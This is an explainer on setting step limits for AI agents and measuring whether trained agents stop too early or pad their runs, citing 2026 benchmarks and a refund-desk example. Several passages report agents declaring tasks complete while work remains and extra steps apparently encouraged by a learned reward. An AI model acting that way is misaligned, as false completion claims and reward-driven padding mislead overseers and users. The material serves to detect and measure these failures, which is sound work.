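The lengths of successful runs show how much room an agent needs. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, use them to adjust the limit automatically. If K is the current limit and P₉₀ is the length that 90% of recent successes stay within, the next limit is

(1 − α)K + α(P₉₀ + Δ).

Here Δ leaves room for longer attempts, and α sets how quickly the limit changes. On AppWorld, success stopped improving beyond a certain limit, and the method's limit settled in that range whether it started at 10 steps or 50. The method also had higher success rates than schedules that only increase the limit, and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step.

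The formula needs care when a learned reward decides which runs count as successes. If the reward accepts runs that stopped too early, their short lengths lower the limit. The lower limit then cuts off more real successes, so the next limit is calculated from even shorter runs.

Pooling different tasks can cause the same problem even when every label is correct. Suppose 100 successes include 92 simple refunds of at most 14 steps and eight split-payment refunds of at least 22. P₉₀ is at most 14, so with five steps of headroom the limit would settle at 19 or below and cut off every split-payment refund.

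A developer can avoid both problems by choosing the limit as follows.

1. Decide whether users will face a limit. If they will, use theirs in the final stage of training and show the agent how many steps remain.
2. Run the current agent with a very generous limit, several times per task, and have a program or a person verify the successes.
3. Count how many successes finish within each possible limit, separately for each type of task. If many finish close to the generous limit, raise it and repeat, because even longer successes may be missing.
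4. Take the 90th percentile for the hardest type of task that the agent should learn, and add headroom.
5. Repeat the measurement as the agent improves, again with the generous limit. Successes from ordinary training runs can never be longer than the current limit, so they understate the room that the agent needs.

For example, a trial with a limit of 60 steps might produce 50 verified split-payment refunds.

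| Possible limit | Successes that finish in time |
|---|---|
| 22 steps | 20 of 50 |
| 26 steps | 38 of 50 |
| 30 steps | 45 of 50 |
| 36 steps | 49 of 50 |
| 60 steps | 50 of 50 |

The 90th percentile length of successful runs is 30 steps. With only 50 successes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 36, so 36 is a sensible first limit. A limit of 22 would discard 60% of the successes and train the agent only on the quickest.

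Before raising a limit, the developer should check how failed runs end. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy tasks, agents chose to end 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs, and only 219 reached the limit. A higher limit is unlikely to help an agent that stops before reaching the current one. The developer can check whether training taught the agent to stop early by testing it with a limit well above the one used in training, as Shen and colleagues did.

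## Measuring whether a trained agent stops at the right time

The signs logged during training can suggest that an agent quits early or pads its runs, but average length can't confirm either, because a short run may be efficient or unfinished. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on engineering tasks with budgets of several hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 typically used 21% of their time budget. They gained the fewest points relative to that budget but the most relative to the time they worked.

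To judge whether an agent stopped at the right time, a developer has to estimate the value of the work it did not do. Stopping can be right even when the task has failed. *BAGEN* (2026) ended runs as soon as the model predicted that it could not finish. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

A test also has to count both stopping too early and continuing too long, because reducing one error can increase the other. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes analysis tasks in which an early requirement fails, so the agent should stop. Telling GPT-6 Astra that a justified stop counts as completing the task raised its share of correct stops from 23% to 79%, but on tasks where it should have continued, the share it got right fell from 82% to 67%.

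### Runs that ended with points left to gain

Zheng and colleagues used two benchmarks that score work while a run is still in progress. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The researchers analysed 665 AutoLab runs and applied each task's grading program to every version of the work that an agent saved. FrontierSWE is a public collection of 1,517 software-engineering runs by nine models, with a limit of 20 hours per run. A complete record of grades exists for 724 of those runs. In both benchmarks, a run's score is its best result so far, out of 100.

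On AutoLab, the agent chose to end 65.6% of runs, at a median of 32% of the budget. In 86.7% of these runs, it wrote in its final message that the task was complete. On FrontierSWE, 77.4% of runs ended before the deadline. The FrontierSWE records don't include the reason, but nearly all of these runs ended soon after the agent submitted work.

To estimate how much the stopped runs would have gained by continuing, the researchers compared each one with other runs by the same model on the same task that were still going at the moment of the stop and had scores within 5 points of its score. By the deadline, these runs had gained a further 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. They may have differed from the stopped runs in ways the score did not capture, such as being based on a more promising idea. Stricter matching on AutoLab, which also compared recent progress, still gave gains of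 4.7 to 8.4 points.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if, after each early ending, the agent had used the leftover time for a fresh attempt. They used other recorded runs as the fresh attempts and kept the best score. This raised the calculated scores by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE within the same time limit, though the agents worked for longer in total. The gains show that the leftover time could have been useful, but not that the stopped runs would have improved if they had continued.

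Restarting also requires a reliable way to choose between attempts. Keeping the last attempt's final state instead of the best result scored about 8 points lower than a single run. A developer who has only a learned reward could make a similar mistake by choosing an attempt that confidently stopped early over one that succeeded.

### Why the agents stopped when they did

The agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. The last submission before a stop set a new best score 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for other submissions in the same runs. Once the researchers accounted for the time since the last submission, neither the current score nor recent improvement predicted stopping.

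Headroom, the gap between a run's best score and the level other runs reach on the task, is a better guide to whether a run will keep improving than how long it has gone without improvement. In one example, two runs by the same model had both gone about 10% of the budget without improving. The run at 65 points went on to gain 22.7 more, while the run at 91 points gained only 1.0.

Zheng and colleagues explain this with a simple stopping model. Each further step has some chance of producing an improvement, and the agent should continue if

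chance of improvement × expected size of improvement > cost of the step.

The data suggest that a long stretch without progress lowers the chance of improvement but not the size of the improvement, which depends on headroom. For example, a step might deduct 0.5 points and have a 10% chance of improvement, which falls to 6% after a long stretch without progress.

| Expected improvement | Value of a step at 10% | Value of a step at 6% | Best choice |
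|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.0 | 0.6 | Continue in both cases |
| 7 points | 0.7 | 0.42 | Continue at 10%, stop at 6% |
| 1 point | 0.1 | 0.06 | Stop in both cases |

Lack of progress changes the decision only in the middle row. The researchers estimate that in real runs it changed the decision at about 20% of steps on AutoLab and 28% on FrontierSWE.

For the support desk's split-payment refund, headroom is zero once the customer has the correct refund. Until then, it is the full value of the task, even if the agent has submitted a confident summary.

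### Near misses and refused stops

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives partial credit, on 46 command-line tasks. A run passes if it earns at least 0.95 of the available reward. The agent itself ended 124 of the failed runs, and 14 of those had earned 0.75 or more. The researchers call these false finishes.

Half of the 14 came from a single task, on which seven models stopped at 0.80 to 0.87 with roughly 20 minutes left. That task's hidden checks may have been unusually hard to anticipate. The researchers did not make the agents continue, so nobody knows how many would have passed. Early stopping was also less common than running out of time, which happened in 79% of failed runs.

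A direct way to test whether further work is worthwhile is to make an agent continue after it tries to stop. In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 or 24 hours to speed up AI software, and a program told any agent that tried to finish early to keep working. In three runs that the researchers selected, the score rose by 7.3%, 14.0% and 24.8% after the agent had declared the task complete, but three selected runs can't show how often this happens. These tasks also have no natural endpoint, so there is almost always something left to improve when an agent stops.

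In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) ran a larger test on a 7-billion-parameter search agent. A separate model checked whether the agent had found evidence for every fact it needed. On 511 questions where the agent had stopped without full evidence, the researchers made it continue until the evidence was complete or it reached eight rounds of searching. Accuracy rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Accuracy was 31.1% when the agent always continued to eight rounds, so searching past the point of full evidence did not help.

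The gain came mostly from questions where the extra searches completed the evidence. Accuracy on those rose by 26.2 points, compared with 2.7 points on the rest. But the test covered only stops that the checking model had flagged, so it gives little evidence of how often continuing would turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### What else could cause early stopping

None of these studies shows that a learned reward caused the early stops. The rewards used to train the agents are not public, and several other explanations fit the same behaviour.

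An agent can learn when to stop from the examples it copies. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding agent on its own runs, which they had cut short and ended with a submission. They used no learned reward. Cutting each run after its tests had passed twice on the same code reduced the trained agent's costs by 30.0% and its success rate by 1.2 points. When the cuts came at random earlier points, the agent learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of tasks.

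An agent that misjudges whether it has finished can do unnecessary work as well as stop too early. When an agent's tests first passed, Yang and colleagues asked it whether to submit its code. It said yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although its code was already correct in most of the cases where it continued.

Losing track of progress can also keep an agent from finishing a task. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents lists of small jobs and a target number to complete. Blocking the agent from finishing early did not help it reach the target on any list. A controller that also tracked the remaining jobs raised success to between 25% and 50%.

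**Habits from chat training.** In a chat, a model usually answers and then waits for the user. An agent could carry this habit into long tasks, which would fit the tendency to stop after submitting work. But a submission is also a sensible time to consider whether the work is finished, so stopping there is weak evidence for any one cause. In about 11% of the AutoLab stops, the agent announced a next step and ended its turn, wrote a tool call as ordinary text, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there.

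The software that runs the agent also affects how well it does. *SkillHorizon* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's success on the same 50 tasks varied markedly between agent programs. *Compiled Agency* (2026) found that the choice of model was the main predictor of how long an agent worked, and that visible signs of progress added little to the prediction. This suggests that models differ in how long they work, but does not show which part of their training caused the difference.

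Some developers already guard against early stopping when they train on a judge's scores. *Long-MDR* penalizes failed runs that stop after very few tool calls. This suggests that its developers saw a risk, but it isn't evidence that the judge would have caused early stopping without the penalty.

### An experiment to separate the causes

To separate these causes, researchers would need to train the agents themselves. They could make four versions of one base model, with or without chat training and with short or ordinary demonstrations. The short set would contain the quickest successful run on each task, and the ordinary set would contain a randomly chosen successful run. They would then train one copy of each version with a learned reward and another with a reward from a program that checks whether the agent actually succeeded.

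This gives eight trained agents, or 24 with three repeats of each. Repeats matter because Yang and colleagues' results varied between training runs, from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.2. The tasks, step limit, agent software and amount of training should be the same for all of them.

The researchers would then make each agent keep working after a sample of its attempts to stop, and measure how much the success rate rises. In half of these cases, they would also give the agent an accurate list of unfinished work.

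| Cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Learned reward | Refusing stops helps the copy trained on the learned reward more than the copy trained on true success |
| Short demonstrations | Refusing stops helps more after short demonstrations, even before reinforcement learning |
| Chat training | Refusing stops helps more after chat training, with other training unchanged |
| Poor self-checking | Agents complete far more work when they receive the list |

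Suppose refusing stops raises success by 6 points before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, refusing stops raises success by 13 points for the copy trained on the learned reward and by 4 points for the copy trained on true success. The 9-point difference between the copies would then be due to the learned reward, while the initial 6 points would be due to causes that predate reinforcement learning.

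Several causes may act together. A learned reward can strengthen a habit the agent learned from demonstrations, so the researchers should compare the two rewards separately for each starting version. The list is the least specific test because it could help an agent regardless of why it stopped.

A developer who wants to check only the reward can run a smaller version. It needs one starting agent, two trained copies and a set of training tasks with a reliable checker.

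### Refusing a sample of stops

The same measure works for a single agent. It is stricter than the check-again prompt described under step limits, because the agent cannot simply confirm its answer. The developer should:

1. Run the agent on tasks outside its training set, with a generous step limit.
2. Choose a random sample of its stops, including those that look correct, and save two copies of the environment at each one.
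3. Leave one copy unchanged. In the other, refuse the stop with a neutral message that does not suggest anything is wrong, and let the agent continue for a fixed number of steps.
4. Check true success in both copies, and count the gains and the correct results spoiled.

Suppose the support desk tests 200 stops in a simulated payment system.

| When the agent stopped | Correct after continuing | Wrong after continuing |
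|---|---|---|
| Correct: 90 | 83 | 7 |
| Wrong: 110 | 33 | 77 |

When the agent continued, 33 failures became successes and 7 successes became failures, for example because it issued a second refund. The success rate rose from 45% to 58%, a gain of 13 points. The earlier method for paired results gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 19 points, so the agent was stopping too early on at least some tasks.

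Refusing every stop may still not be worthwhile. If the agent takes 12 more steps on average and each carries a penalty of 0.01, the extra steps add 0.12 in penalties for an average gain of 0.13. The gain comes entirely from the wrong results, where continuing succeeds 30% of the time. A better agent would continue only in those cases.

Counting only the 33 gains also misses some premature stops. If the hard stage succeeds 40% of the time, 33 successes would take about 82 attempts, and the other 49 would fail even though trying was worthwhile. Continuing several times from each saved copy gives a better estimate of whether each stop was premature.

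A low gain does not prove that the agent stopped at the right time. After its attempt to stop is refused, the agent may repeat old checks or lose track of what remains, as in Cai and colleagues' study. The developer should read some of the continued runs to see whether the agent attempted the missing work.

### Using human review

If no program can check the result, people can review a sample. They only need to compare pairs in which continuing changed the records that the outcome is based on, because otherwise the result is the same. On the support desk, these records include the refunds issued and the balances in both payment systems.

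Suppose continuing changed the records in 80 of the 200 cases, and reviewers examine 40 of those pairs at random. They find 16 gains and 4 spoiled results, a net gain of 12 in 40, or 30%. Since the records changed in 40% of the 200 cases, the estimated overall gain is 0.40 × 0.30 = 12 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 4 to 20 points, which is wider than if they had examined all 80 pairs but still above zero.

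Reviewers should not know which copy came from the original stop, and they should inspect the records before reading the agent's summary. For *BABA-Bench*, two people classified agents' final summaries without seeing the grades. Their agreement score was 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and other reviewers settled the disagreements. Random errors make the gain look smaller. If reviewers misjudge 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a true gain of 13 points appears as about 10.

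### Comparing matched runs

If an environment cannot be saved and resumed, the developer can compare stopped runs with runs in which the same agent reached the same stage of the same tasks but continued. In the refund example, suppose 60 runs stopped after step 12 without a refund, while 50 matched runs continued and 20 of them succeeded. This suggests that continuing has a 40% chance of success.

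This estimate may be too optimistic for the stopped runs. An agent might continue because it has noticed the mismatch between the payment systems, which would also help it fix the problem. The developer should therefore match runs on what the agent has found as well as on how many steps it has taken. Where possible, the developer can check the estimate by refusing a small number of stops and making the agent continue.

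### Replaying shorter runs to find padding

To measure padding, a developer needs to know whether shorter runs would have succeeded just as often. Yang and colleagues checked this by replaying coding agents' recorded commands and testing the code after each one. The agents never saw the results.

In the agent program mini-SWE-agent, the model Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of such runs, yet in at least 80% of the runs the agent submitted the code it already had when the tests passed. *SynthDCB* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that control devices. When all runs were cut off at turn 10, the share of goals achieved was 19.0 to 44.8 percentage points higher than when only runs that the agent had ended by then were counted.

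Replay is also precise, because it compares each run with a shorter version of itself. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, detecting a 2-point change in success took 56 tasks with replay and 1,184 with separate runs.

They split the effect of a stopping rule into three parts:

change in success = −(share of runs cut short) × (share of those whose code later changed) × (net repairs per change).

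Net repairs are the changes after a stopping rule's cutoff that fixed the code minus those that broke it, divided by all changes after the cutoff. A rule that stopped after two passing tests on the same code lowered success by 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent and by 2.8 points in another program, SWE-agent. Both programs used the same model, and its changes after the cutoff were about equally useful. But the model changed the code after the cutoff in 40% of the runs that the rule shortened in SWE-agent, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent.

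A developer can apply the same method to the support desk by restoring the records to their state at several points in a run. Suppose 100 runs each took 32 steps. The developer gives every shortened copy the same final message as the full run, so that only the missing steps can change the learned reward.

| Cut after | Correct refunds | Fixed later | Broken later | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
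| 12 steps | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 22 steps | 38 | 5 | 3 | 0.62 |
| 26 steps | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 32 steps (full run) | 40 | – | – | 0.70 |

Success stops changing after about 26 steps, but the learned reward rises from 0.63 to 0.70 over the last six steps, so those steps are probably padding that the reward encouraged. If the reward had stayed at 0.63, they would still be wasted effort, but the reward would not have encouraged them. With 100 runs, the margin of error on the change in success is about 3 points, so the developer cannot rule out a small benefit from the extra steps.

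The developer should repeat the replay for each type of task before discouraging the extra steps, because a final check that changes nothing on simple refunds may still catch errors on split payments.
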